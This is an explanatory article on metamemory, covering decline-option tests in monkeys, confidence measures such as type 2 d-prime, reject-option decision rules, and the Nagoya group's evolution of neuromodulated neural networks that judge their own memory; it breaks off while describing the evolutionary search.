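# Metamemory in neural networks: how evolution and training produce systems that judge their own memory

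## What is metamemory, and how is it tested without words?

Metamemory is the ability to judge whether one remembers something and to use that judgment to guide behaviour. A student uses metamemory when she skips an exam question because she can't recall the answer, and so does someone who writes down a phone number because he doubts he will remember it. The judgment can be right even when the memory has failed. A student who correctly senses that she has forgotten a date won't get the mark, but she can spend the time on other questions.

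The psychologist John Flavell coined the word "metamemory" around 1970. In a review of memory research that year, Endel Tulving and Stephen Madigan described human memory's knowledge of its own knowledge as one of its truly unique features. Later researchers doubted that only humans have metamemory and looked for it in dolphins, monkeys, apes, rats and pigeons. Some have since looked for it in artificial neural networks, which are computer programs made of simple connected units. In *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, Yamato, Suzuki and Arita (2022) of Nagoya University reported that small networks evolved to decline a memory test when their stored memory had decayed. Neither a monkey nor a network of that size can say that it has forgotten something, so experimenters have to infer its judgment of its memory from a choice.

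### Remembering, and judging what one remembers

The usual model of metamemory comes from the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens and has two levels. The object level stores, keeps and retrieves memories, and the meta level holds an imperfect model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, as when the student senses that the date is missing. Control is the flow in the other direction, as when she stops searching and moves on, or spends another hour on the chapter a week before the exam.

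Since the meta level works from a model, it can go wrong even when memory itself is unaffected. High altitude lowers people's sense that they know things but doesn't affect their recall. Alcohol impairs recall without changing the sense of knowing.

Psychologists sort these judgments by when a person makes them. A judgment of learning comes during study and predicts whether the person will remember the material later. A feeling of knowing typically comes after recall has failed, when a person cannot produce the name of a city but is sure she would recognise it on a map. An early experiment by J. T. Hart in 1965 found these feelings to be a fairly accurate guide to what was in memory. A confidence judgment comes after an answer and rates how likely that answer is to be right. Timing matters because it changes the evidence available. Someone who has just answered a question has also experienced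 how long the answer took, and slow answers are more often wrong.

A person can put any of these judgments into words. For subjects that cannot, Hampton's 2009 review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, sets out what an experiment needs. The subject must do something the experimenter can score, such as picking out a picture it saw earlier, and the scores must vary so that there are failures to compare with the subject's judgments. The subject must also do something else that could reveal monitoring, such as skipping a question. The experimenter then has to check that the skipped questions are the ones the subject did not know. This check is strongest when the experimenter controls what the subject knows, for instance by never giving it the answer.

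### A memory test that the subject may decline

The first published test of this kind on an animal used a bottlenose dolphin. In 1995 J. D. Smith and colleagues trained it to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, then added a third paddle that replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin used the third paddle mostly for tones at or just below 2,100 hertz, where the task was hardest. However, this tested hearing rather than memory. It was also flawed, as Hampton points out, because the pitch of the tone identified the hard trials, so the dolphin could simply have learned which tones were rewarded less often.

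Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, applied the decline option to memory. His subjects were two male rhesus macaques, and a trial ran as follows:

1. The monkey sees a picture, called the sample.
2. The sample disappears and a delay follows. During training Hampton had gradually lengthened this delay until the monkeys scored somewhere between chance and perfection.
3. On two-thirds of trials the monkey now chooses between taking a memory test and declining it. On the remaining third it can only take the test.
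4. If the monkey takes the test, the sample reappears among other pictures and the monkey has to pick it out.
5. A correct pick earns a favoured food and a wrong pick earns nothing. Declining earns a less desirable food, but earns it every time.

A test is forced if the monkey has to take it, and chosen if the monkey could have declined but took it anyway. Forced tests provide a baseline. Without them, high accuracy on chosen tests might show only that the monkey has a good memory.

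Suppose, for example, that a monkey remembers the sample on 60 trials out of 100 and gets all of those right. On the other 40 it guesses among four pictures and gets 10 right, so it scores 70% on forced tests. If it declines tests at random, it will also score 70% on the tests it takes, because they are a random selection of the same trials. Now suppose it declines three-quarters of the tests when it has forgotten the sample, but only a tenth when it remembers. It takes 64 tests in 100 and gets 56.5 of them right on average, a score of 88%. Its memory is no better than before, so the extra 18 points come entirely from its choice of which tests to decline.

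Hampton found that the monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on forced ones. If a monkey is tracking its memory, it should also decline more often as that memory gets weaker. To test this, Hampton left out the sample on some trials, so the monkeys had nothing to remember, and they overwhelmingly declined. He also varied the delay, and the monkeys declined more often after long delays than after short ones. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox that reviews the earlier animal work, reports that matching got worse as the delay grew, but the monkeys' performance stayed strong even at long delays when they could decline.

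The trial without a sample is probably the most informative of these. On an ordinary trial, a monkey that was inattentive when the sample appeared might decline the test because it recognises its own inattentive state, from its posture for example, without consulting its memory. That would explain why monkeys do better on tests they choose than on tests they are forced to take. It does not easily explain why an otherwise attentive monkey declines when the sample is left out. Hampton notes that this explanation would also have to assume that the appearance of a sample makes the monkey attentive.

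The monkey also has to decide whether to take the test before it sees the test pictures. It therefore cannot decline because it notices itself hesitating between them, and a strong attraction to a familiar picture cannot prevent it from declining. The pictures changed every day, which stopped the monkeys from learning that particular pictures were hard. These precautions exclude several simpler explanations, though researchers still dispute what the behaviour proves about an animal's access to its own memory.

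Accounts differ on how many monkeys passed. Yamato and colleagues write that one of the two met the criteria, which were to be more accurate when declining was possible and to decline more often when memory was weaker. Hampton's own review reports both results for "monkeys" and mentions no animal that failed. Yamato and colleagues do not say which monkey failed or which criterion it missed, and they may have applied a stricter standard than he did. It seems safer to treat "one of two" as their reading of the experiment than as an agreed result.

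Two animals are a small sample, so the later work carries more weight. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, tested six monkeys. These monkeys were also more accurate when they could decline the test, and the behaviour carried over to new kinds of test. Several groups have given pigeons comparable tests, but the birds have not reliably shown the same pattern, so not every trainable animal passes.

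Other tests also work without words. In one, experimenters hide food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the animal and sometimes not. The animal can choose a tube at once or first bend down and look through the tubes. Chimpanzees, orangutans and rhesus monkeys mostly looked first when they had not seen the food being hidden and chose directly when they had. The evidence for capuchin monkeys was less clear. In another test, the animal indicates its confidence after answering. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace showed rhesus monkeys six pictures, then nine pictures that included one of the original six. The monkey touched the picture it took to be the old one and then, before learning whether it was right, touched one of two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the low-confidence icon always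 brought a small reward. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers than after errors. However, because the monkey has already answered, it could judge how it did from how quickly it responded. Hampton's test avoids this problem, and the Nagoya group adapted it for its networks.

### Networks and evolutionary search

An experimenter can see which choice a living monkey makes but has to guess at most of what produced it. Yamato and colleagues used artificial networks because an experimenter can read every internal value in a simulation at every moment. They acknowledge that whether one can make sense of those values is a separate question.

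Such a network is made of neurons, small calculations loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each number by the weight of its connection, and adds up the products. It then passes the sum through a function that squeezes it into a fixed range. The Nagoya networks use the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1. For example, a neuron that receives 1 through a weight of 2 and 0.5 through a weight of −1 has a sum of 1.5 and an output of about 0.91. A neuron with a positive output raises another neuron's sum if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The network's behaviour depends on which neurons connect to which, and with what weights.

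A network whose connections all run forward from input to output keeps no trace of a past input unless the network itself has changed. Recurrent connections are one way to keep a trace, because they make a neuron's output part of its own input, or an earlier neuron's input, at a later moment. For example, a neuron might connect to itself with a weight of 2. If a brief input drives its output to 0.9, the next output is tanh(2 × 0.9), or about 0.95, and the output then settles near 0.96 and stays there with no further input. The neuron has stored the fact that an input occurred. With a weight of 0.5, its output would instead fall from 0.9 to 0.42, then 0.21, then 0.10, which is a simple form of forgetting. A network can also store information by changing its weights as it runs, and the Nagoya networks do this as well.

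Evolutionary search uses trial and error on a population of candidate networks to find weights that let a network do the task. The Nagoya group used a variant of a genetic algorithm, in which a list of numbers called a genome specifies each network's weights, the types of its neurons, and the settings that govern how its weights change. The program builds a network from each genome, lets it attempt the task many times, and scores it. Genomes with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation, a step called selection. The program then varies the copies at random, usually by adjusting a few numbers slightly. Most changes lower the score or have no effect, but a few raise it, and these accumulate over many generations.

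The score in such a search depends only on behaviour. A network earns reward for correct answers and for declining sensibly, regardless of how it arrives at either. If checking its own memory is a good way to earn reward, the search may find a network that does so, but it may also find one that uses a simpler trick to earn as much. A high score therefore does not show whether a network checks its memory.

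### How well does a system know what it knows?

If a subject does better on tests it chooses to take than on tests it is forced to take, its decisions to decline tests are related to its memory. This advantage does not by itself measure how good the subject's judgment is, which requires separating two qualities that the everyday phrase "knowing what you know" combines.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. A system is well calibrated if, of all the answers to which it attaches 70% confidence, about 70% are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the system's right answers from its wrong ones. It is quite possible to have either without the other. Imagine three systems that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

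| System | Confidence it states | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every answer | perfect | none |
| B | 99% on the 70 right answers, 90% on the 30 wrong ones | poor: 96% on average, against 70% right | perfect |
| C | 90% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right; 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are right | perfect | partial |

System A's average confidence is correct, but its ratings don't show which answers are wrong, so they can't help a user decide which ones to double-check. System B's ratings are all too high, yet a user who learned to check the answers it rated 90 would catch every error. A subject deciding which tests to decline needs discrimination most of all, plus a sensible cut-off.

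Often the only data are claims to know or not to know, or choices to take or decline a test, with no graded confidence. It is misleading to score these by agreement, the share of cases in which the system claims to know and is right, or claims not to know and is wrong. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and claims to know every time. Its agreement is 90%, although it has shown no self-knowledge. A second system is just as accurate, but claims to know on 72 of its 90 right answers and on only 2 of its 10 wrong ones. Its agreement is lower, at (72 + 8)/100, or 80%, even though it shows real self-knowledge by flagging 8 of its 10 errors.

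Scoring right and wrong answers separately solves this problem. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics these measures come from, distinguishes type 1 judgments, which are about the world (which of these pictures did I see?), from type 2 judgments, which are about one's own type 1 answers. The type 2 hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that the system judges to be right. The type 2 false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that it judges to be right. The system that always judges itself right has H = 1 and F = 1, so its judgments don't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The other system has H = 0.8 and F = 0.2.

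Type 2 d-prime combines the two rates into one number:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It turns a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. The system with H = 0.8 and F = 0.2 therefore has a d′ of 1.68. Any system that claims to know as often when it is wrong as when it is right has a d′ of zero. At least if the bell curves fit, d′ does not depend on how readily a system claims to know. A much more cautious system, which claims to know on half of its right answers and 4.6% of its wrong ones, also has a d′ of about 1.68.

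The d′ of a system that always claims to know is undefined, because z(1) is infinite. A common fix adds half a case to each count of claims and one case to each total. With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, this gives rates of 90.5/91 and 10.5/11, and a d′ of about 0.85 for a system with no self-knowledge. A d′ based on only a few wrong answers can therefore be misleading.

The decline option fits the same scheme, with "takes the test" in place of "claims to know". A monkey that declines a test never shows what it would have answered, but the forced tests provide an estimate, assuming they contain the same mix of good and bad memories as the trials with a choice. In the invented example above, the monkey would get 70 answers in 100 right if it took every test. It takes 56.5 of those 70 tests, so H is 0.81, and 7.5 of the 30 it would get wrong, so F is 0.25. This gives a d′ of about 1.54.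 With a simulated network, the experimenter can run the declined test anyway and look at the answer, so no estimate is needed.

When confidence is graded, researchers don't have to choose a single cut-off. They can count every answer above some level of confidence as a claim to know, calculate H and F, then lower the level and repeat. Plotting H against F for all the levels gives the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An area of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. System A in the table scores 0.5, system C about 0.79, and system B 1 despite its inflated confidence. The area depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so testing whether the stated percentages can be trusted also requires measuring calibration.

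## When does it pay to know whether one remembers?

When one of Hampton's monkeys declined a test, it gave up a chance at a favoured food for a guaranteed but less desirable one. Whether that was a good trade depends on how likely the monkey was to pass and how much it valued the lesser food. The same calculation applies to an evolved network. Selection can favour knowing whether one remembers only where this knowledge raises the network's score, which it doesn't do under many reward schemes.

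### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0, and declining the test earns r, which is between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, taking the test earns p on average. An agent therefore earns the most by taking the test when p is greater than r and declining when p is less.

A penalty for errors raises the threshold. If a correct answer earns R, an error earns W and declining earns D, taking the test earns pR + (1 − p)W on average, which is more than D when p > (D − W)/(R − W). With R = 1, W = 0 and D = r, the threshold is r again. If declining earns 0.3 and an error loses a point instead of earning nothing, the threshold rises from 0.3 to 1.3/2 = 0.65.

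The classic statement of the rule comes from engineering. Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters from a noisy signal, and weighted errors, rejections (characters the machine declines to identify) and correct readings to find the best possible system. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out how the error rate of such a system depends on how often it rejects. Later authors call the result Chow's rule and usually write it in terms of penalties. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020), the penalty is 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer. The system should answer only if its most probable answer has a probability above 1 − c. This is the rule derived above with r = 1 − c, so a penalty of 0.2 for a rejection corresponds to a reward of 0.8 for declining.

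### What the judgment is worth

Suppose an agent remembers the sample on half its trials and is then right 95% of the time. On the other half it has forgotten and guesses among five pictures, so it is right 20% of the time. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining the test earns 0.3. Taking every test earns an average of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.575 per trial, and declining every test earns 0.3. Both policies are blind, since neither uses information about the agent's memory. If the agent can tell when it has forgotten and declines only then, it earns an average of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.625.

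That is only 0.05 better than always taking the test, because declining earns just 0.1 more than a guess does, and only on half the trials. Other values of r give a different picture:

| Reward for declining (r) | Always take the test | Always decline | Decline only when it has forgotten | Advantage over the better blind policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.1 | 0.525 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 0 |
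| 0.3 | 0.575 | 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.05 |
| 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.7625 | 0.1875 |
| 0.8 | 0.575 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.075 |
| 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

When the reward for declining, r, is below 0.2, even a pure guess earns more than declining, so the agent should take every test. When r is above 0.95, it should decline every test, including those it would almost certainly pass. Knowing whether it remembers helps the agent only when r is between these two values. The advantage peaks at 0.1875 when r is 0.575, where always taking the test and always declining earn the same.

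More generally, suppose the agent remembers on a share m of trials, with accuracy a when it remembers and g when it guesses, and receives a reward r for declining the test. If it knows whether it remembers, its advantage over always taking the test is (1 − m)(r − g), and its advantage over always declining is m(a − r). The value of self-knowledge is the smaller of these two advantages. As r varies, this value peaks at m(1 − m)(a − g), which is highest when memory fails half the time. An agent with the same accuracies that remembered on 90% of trials could gain at most 0.0675, and one that never forgot could gain nothing. An experimenter who hopes to see metamemory evolve therefore needs agents whose memory often fails and a reward for declining that is neither too low nor too high.

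Declining can also save time. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a 2024 model by Callaway and colleagues that treats recall as a search that takes effort. In that model, a feeling of knowing is useful because it ends searches that are unlikely to succeed and sustains those that still might.

So far the agent has judged its memory perfectly. Suppose instead that it behaves like the imaginary monkey of the previous section, which declined three-quarters of tests when it had forgotten and a tenth when it remembered. With r at 0.575, it would earn about 0.697 per trial, well above 0.575. With r at 0.3, it would earn 0.58, barely more than 0.575, so a fairly good judgment would be almost worthless. At that r, the agent loses 0.65 on average (0.95 − 0.3) by declining a test when it remembers, but only 0.1 by taking one when it has forgotten.

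An agent that is unsure of its memory should therefore lean towards the less harmful mistake. If it believes with probability q that it remembers, its chance of being right is 0.2 + 0.75q. This is above 0.3 whenever q is above about 0.13, so the agent should take the test even when it is 80% sure that it has forgotten. An observer might think it overconfident even though its beliefs were accurate.

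### Why a yes-or-no signal is enough

The rule requires only knowing whether the probability exceeds the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that if the threshold is 0.8, the system answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. They use this fact to train classifiers that learn when to reject without estimating probabilities. A system can also apply a threshold to a quantity that isn't a probability. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that, for any rejection penalty, some cut-off on a ratio of two probability densities reproduces Chow's rule.

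An evolved network can benefit fully from knowing whether it remembers if it has a signal that is high when it remembers and low when it has forgotten. Selection on the score therefore favours discrimination, not calibration. If the signal is too high by a constant amount, raising the cut-off by the same amount corrects the error exactly. Less regular errors are harder to correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes of data can do better.

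Calibration could matter if r changed from trial to trial and memories varied in strength. The agent would then need to decline a mediocre memory when r was high and act on it when r was low, which requires a graded signal it can compare with r. When r is fixed, selection does not favor such a signal.

An agent can get most of the benefit of self-knowledge from a cue other than the memory itself. Suppose half the trials have a short delay, after which the agent remembers 90% of the time, and half have a long delay, after which it remembers 10% of the time, so that it still remembers on half of all trials. If it ignores its memory and declines only after long delays, it earns 0.725 per trial when r is 0.575. That is 0.15 more than either blind policy earns, and the gain is 80% of what perfect self-knowledge would add. Reading the memory itself would add only another 0.0375, and evolutionary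 search might never find that improvement if it required several changes to the network at once. To find out which cue a network uses, an experimenter has to vary memory while holding the delay constant, or find the signal inside the network.

### When selection favours a false belief

Some researchers argue that selection can favour inaccurate beliefs about oneself. The best-known model is in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler 2009; published in *Nature* in 2011). Two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one takes the resource. Each individual overestimates or underestimates the other's strength by a fixed amount, with equal probability, and may also have a constant bias about its own strength. It claims the resource if it believes it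 is the stronger one.

Whether overconfidence evolves depends on the ratio of the resource's value to the cost of a fight. Above 3/2, the only stable population consists of overconfident individuals, whose bias is as large as the error in judging others. Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable, and so is an unbiased population if the errors are small enough. Below 1/3, underconfidence can take over. When Johnson and Fowler let the errors follow a bell curve, overconfidence evolved above a ratio of about 0.7 and underconfidence below it, and unbiased individuals were stable only exactly at that threshold. The bias also grew with the uncertainty.

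A false belief can be beneficial here. Suppose the resource is worth 3, a fight subtracts 1 from the payoff, and an individual is slightly weaker than its unbiased rival. If the individual claims the resource, half the time the rival overestimates it and holds back, and half the time they fight and it loses. Claiming therefore earns ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 on average. An individual that correctly believed itself weaker would not claim, and would earn nothing.

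However, the accurate individual loses only because in the model it follows a poor rule, which is to claim the resource whenever it believes it is stronger, regardless of the stakes. Overconfidence compensates for that rule. An individual that weighed the value of the resource against the chance of a fight and the harm it would do could make the same claims with accurate beliefs. Johnson and Fowler recognise this, and argue that a simple bias may have needed fewer resources, worked faster or been more readily available to natural selection than the calculation.

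Most of the dispute since has been about this step. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, objected that error management theory, which explains biases as a way to avoid the more harmful of two errors, was vague about what a bias is, and that biased behaviour might not be evidence of biased belief. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, similarly distinguished cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which cannot. They thought a proper theory would have to explain how the mechanisms that produce behaviour came to be constrained. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, defended the theory by appealing to such constraints. They argued that brains have limited information and processing power, and that selection can get stuck on a workable bias when every path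 to a better solution passes through a worse one.

*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) tested the distinction with a model and an experiment. In both, when one kind of error had worse consequences than the other, people made fewer of the worse errors and more of the other kind. In the model, this did not require distorted beliefs. Even small differences in consequences had a large effect. A cognitive bias in the model pushed beliefs in the wrong direction only if it was strong. In the experiment, a prime intended to trigger one such bias had no detectable effect on choices.

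The evidence from people also doesn't fit the theory neatly. *Overconfidence is universal?* reports that overconfidence varied systematically with the domain, people's knowledge of the task and the incentives across four populations. It also notes that Johnson and Fowler's model produces underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Anneli Jefferson argues that some findings contradict the error-management account of optimism.

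For an evolved network, the dispute may be partly about wording. Adding a constant to a memory signal has the same effect as lowering the cut-off by that constant, so "overconfident" and "willing to take risks" can describe the same network. A more important difference is that a network taking a metamemory test has no rival. Overconfidence is beneficial in Johnson and Fowler's model partly because stronger but cautious opponents leave resources unclaimed. Other models of this kind also involve competitors, such as the warring states in *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011). A network that takes a test it should have declined does not benefit from anyone else's caution. If some errors do more harm than others, its cut-off can still shift, but it gains nothing by confusing good memories with bad ones.

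### Strategies that use uncertainty

Simulations also show selection favouring strategies that respond to uncertainty. *Meta-control of social learning strategies* (Yaman, Bredeche and colleagues, 2021) simulated a population that repeatedly chose between options whose average rewards changed without warning. Individuals could learn by trial and error, which meant sometimes choosing worse options, or copy either the most successful individual or the majority. Copying the most successful worked well when the options' rewards were easy to tell apart. When the rewards overlapped, the individual who looked most successful had often made the worse choice and been lucky, so copying the majority worked better.

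The researchers then wrote a rule for switching between these methods. An individual learns for itself at first and after any change in the environment. Once the majority's choice also has the highest average reward, it copies the majority. Otherwise, it copies the most successful individual if uncertainty is low and keeps learning for itself if uncertainty is high. A genetic algorithm that searched among rules based on these three signals (change, agreement and uncertainty) produced the same rule.

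In a competition among thirteen strategies, four came to dominate across a wide range of environments, and three of those four used uncertainty. That count overstates the support for using uncertainty, because two of the three were versions of the same rule, one handwritten and one evolved. The fourth strategy used only change and agreement. The handwritten and evolved versions also did poorly on their own when the environment changed gradually, because they relied on detecting a sudden jump in rewards.

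The uncertainty in Yaman and colleagues' simulations was about the world, not about an individual's memory. They also gave most of the successful strategies a signal of that uncertainty, calculated from the choices and rewards of the whole population. Selection only had to produce a way to use the signal, whereas a network that judges its own memory must also evolve the signal.

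## How was metamemory evolved in a neural network?

Takaya Arita's group at Nagoya University needed several attempts to evolve a network that judges its own memory. The group published its first paper on this work in 2014, and Yamato and colleagues described the resulting network in 2022.

These networks belong to a family that *Born to Learn* (2017), a review of the field, calls evolved plastic artificial neural networks. "Plastic" means that a network's connections can change while it runs. Over generations, simulated evolution changes the genome, shaping both the network's starting state and the way it changes with experience. The connections change within a single trial, and in the 2022 network those changes hold the memory of what it has just seen.

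### Attempts before 2022

Sudo, Suzuki and Arita made the first attempt to evolve metamemory in a neural network in a 2014 conference paper, *Can agents with neuromodulation know when they remember?* They gave simulated agents a version of Hampton's monkey task. Yamato and colleagues report that the agents evolved metamemory, and that this partly depended on modulatory neurons. These neurons change how fast their target neurons' incoming connections learn, instead of exciting or inhibiting the targets as ordinary neurons do. They can therefore turn learning on when there is something to store and off afterwards.

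The technique came from *Evolutionary advantages of neuromodulated plasticity* (2008), in which Soltoggio, Bullinaria, Mattiussi and colleagues evolved networks to learn T-mazes. A T-maze is a corridor that ends in a left and a right arm, and the learner has to find out which arm holds the better reward. Networks learned better when the evolutionary search could include modulatory neurons. In 2015, Arnold, Suzuki and Arita gave the Nagoya group a further reason to use these neurons when they found that networks could evolve a cognitive map, an internal representation of their surroundings, when modulatory neurons altered the learning of other modulatory neurons.

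Yamato, Suzuki and Arita (2019), in *Creating metamemory by evolving artificial neural network with neuromodulation*, described the next stage as a cycle of evolving networks, analysing them and refining the measure of metamemory. The analysis was needed because networks could pass the behavioural test for the wrong reasons. Yamato and colleagues later described two kinds of network that did this. One kind declined when the pattern was hard to remember, whatever the state of its memory. For example, a network that stored 10000 badly might decline whenever it saw 10000. The other kind detected forgetting only indirectly, by responding to signs that something had disturbed the network, much as a person might assume he has forgotten a conversation because he knows he had a fever at the time.

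The group's accounts of what it had achieved by mid-2019 don't quite agree. *Evolution of metamemory ability by artificial neural networks with neuromodulation* (Yamato, Suzuki and Arita, 2019), a conference abstract from that July, reported a network that passed the behavioural test by referring to a part of itself that functioned as a memory. The 2022 paper cites the same work but concludes that the agents in that work did not refer to their stored memory. The group may have tightened its standard in between, as its method of refining the measure suggests, but the 2022 paper does not explain the difference.

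Yamato and colleagues blamed the earlier failure on a lack of robustness, and for the 2022 experiment they added random noise to the input of every neuron. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at the neurons that receive the patterns and other signals, and 0.0001 elsewhere. It represents forgetting, according to Nagoya University's Japanese press release, *メタ記憶のコンピュータ内進化に成功！* (2022).

Noise also makes it more useful for a network to consult its memory. Without noise or some other source of chance, the pattern and the delay determine the network's final state, and therefore whether it remembers. A network could then decline exactly when it had forgotten by responding to those two cues alone. With noise, the same network may remember 00001 after 40 steps on one trial and forget it by then on another. When it chooses whether to decline, only its internal state can show which has happened.

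The other change was a constant probe, a value of 0.25 fed during the choice phase to each of the five inputs that normally carry the pattern. Yamato and colleagues intended the probe to signal the current phase to the network and to help the network refer to its memory. A separate input already signals the choice phase, so the second purpose is probably more important. With an input of 0, a connection passes on nothing, whatever its weight, so a memory stored in those weights would have no effect on the rest of the network. With an input of 0.25, a weight of 8 contributes 2 and a weight of −8 contributes −2, so other neurons can respond to the stored memory.

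Yamato and colleagues introduced both changes at once and report no runs with only one of them, so their results cannot show how much either change contributed or whether both were necessary.

### A trial in the 2022 experiment

A trial follows Hampton's design, with strings of digits in place of pictures:

1. **Study.** The network receives a target, which the program picks at random from 00001, 00010, 00100, 01000 and 10000.
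2. **Delay.** The network receives 00000 a varying number of times.
3. **Choice.** On two-thirds of trials, the network receives the choice signal and the probe, and can decline the test for a reward of 0.3. On the other third, the program skips this phase and the network can only take the test.
4. **Test.** The network receives all five patterns one after another in random order. Its answer is the first pattern to which its response exceeds 1/3. A correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or no answer earns nothing.

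A network that has forgotten the target and responds to everything will pick whichever pattern comes first, so it will be right one time in five and earn less on average than it would by declining.

Yamato and colleagues give two contradictory rules for when the network declines the test. In one sentence, it declines if the output is above 1/3, and in the next, it takes the test if the output is 1/3 or more. Their analysis of the evolved network supports the first rule, because the network they analyzed declines when its declining neuron has a positive output.

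The length of the delay comes from a formula:

N = ⌊−1/(λ ln R)⌋ + 1

Here R is a random number between 0 and 1, λ is 0.7, and the brackets mean rounding down. If R is 0.5, the fraction is 2.06 and the delay is 3. Most delays are short, with 24% lasting one step and 49% lasting at most two, but about 13% exceed ten steps. A delay of 40 or more requires R to be above 0.964, which happens on 3.6% of trials. A delay of exactly 40, for which Yamato and colleagues give detailed results, occurs about once in 1,130 trials. Evolution is therefore unlikely to have tuned the network's behaviour at that delay to that particular length.

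On some trials the network receives 00000 in the study phase instead of a target. These trials are unsolvable because there is nothing to remember, so the network can earn a reward only by declining, which earns 1 instead of the usual 0.3. Yamato and colleagues added these trials because they expected them to make declining evolve faster.

Hampton left out the sample to test monkeys that could already decline, whereas the Nagoya networks evolve with these unsolvable trials and receive a large reward for declining them. Declining on these trials is therefore much weaker evidence of metamemory in the networks than in the monkeys.

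The unsolvable trials also strengthen selection for declining on ordinary trials, provided the network uses the same signal for a target it has forgotten and one it never received. Suppose a network can tell only that it has no pattern stored, and that half of the trials on which this happens are unsolvable. Declining on all of them earns 0.65 on average and guessing earns 0.1, an advantage of 0.55. On ordinary trials alone, declining would earn 0.3 and guessing 0.2, an advantage of 0.1. The network could instead evolve a separate detector for a blank study phase, which would earn the same reward on the unsolvable trials without any judgment of forgetting.

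### The network and its learning rule

Each network has seven input neurons. Five receive the digits of the pattern, one receives 1 during the choice phase and 0 otherwise, and one always receives 1. The network can have up to 16 more neurons. Two of these are outputs, and each of the others can be ordinary or modulatory. Evolution determines how many of these others there are, the type of each, and how the neurons connect, including whether they form loops.

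At each step, all the neurons calculate their outputs simultaneously from the other neurons' outputs at the previous step, so a signal takes one step to cross each connection. To give signals time to spread, the program presents each input for three steps, or four in the choice phase. If this applies to every presentation of 00000, a delay of 40 lasts 120 steps.

A connection can change only if at least one modulatory neuron acts on the neuron that receives it. Let x be the output of the sending neuron, y the output of the receiving neuron, and m the total modulatory signal that reaches the receiving neuron. The weight w of the connection then changes by:

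Δw = tanh(m) × η × (Axy + Bx + Cy + D)

The part in brackets extends Hebb's rule, the idea that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. The term with A expresses that idea, the terms with B and C each depend on only one of the two neurons, and D is a constant drift. The learning rate η sets the size of the changes. All five numbers belong to the genome, so evolution searches for the learning rule as well as the network. Since each genome has only one set, the same rule applies to every connection. Connections can still learn at different moments because the modulatory signal m differs from neuron to neuron.

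Suppose a connection has a weight of 2, x is 0.5 and y is 0.8, and the genome specifies η = 10, A = 0.5, B = −0.2, and zero for C and D. The part in brackets is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Suppose also that a modulatory neuron with an output of 0.9 acts on the receiving neuron through a weight of 2, so m is 1.8 and tanh(m) is about 0.947. The connection's weight then rises by 0.947 × 10 × 0.1, or about 0.95, from 2 to about 2.95.

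With the same activity but an m of −1.8, the weight would fall to 1.05. If a second modulatory neuron cancelled the first, m would be zero and the weight would stay at 2, however active the two connected neurons were. Modulatory neurons can therefore allow a memory to be written, protect it from change, or reverse the direction of learning.

### The evolutionary search

The genome stores a table of values, which the program converts into connection weights by cubing each one and multiplying the result by ten. If the cube's absolute value is less than 0.1, the program sets the weight to zero. A value of 0.8 in the genome becomes a weight of 5.12, while 0.4 produces no connection. When the program adds a neuron, it draws the neuron's genome values at random between −1 and 1, so nearly half of the possible connections start out absent. Small mutations can then remove a connection or create one.

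The population contains 300 agents, each with its own network. In every generation, each agent attempts the task 300 times, and its score is the total reward it earns. Before each attempt, the program resets the agent's network with random values. These are presumably the neurons' starting outputs, since random weights would erase what the search had found.

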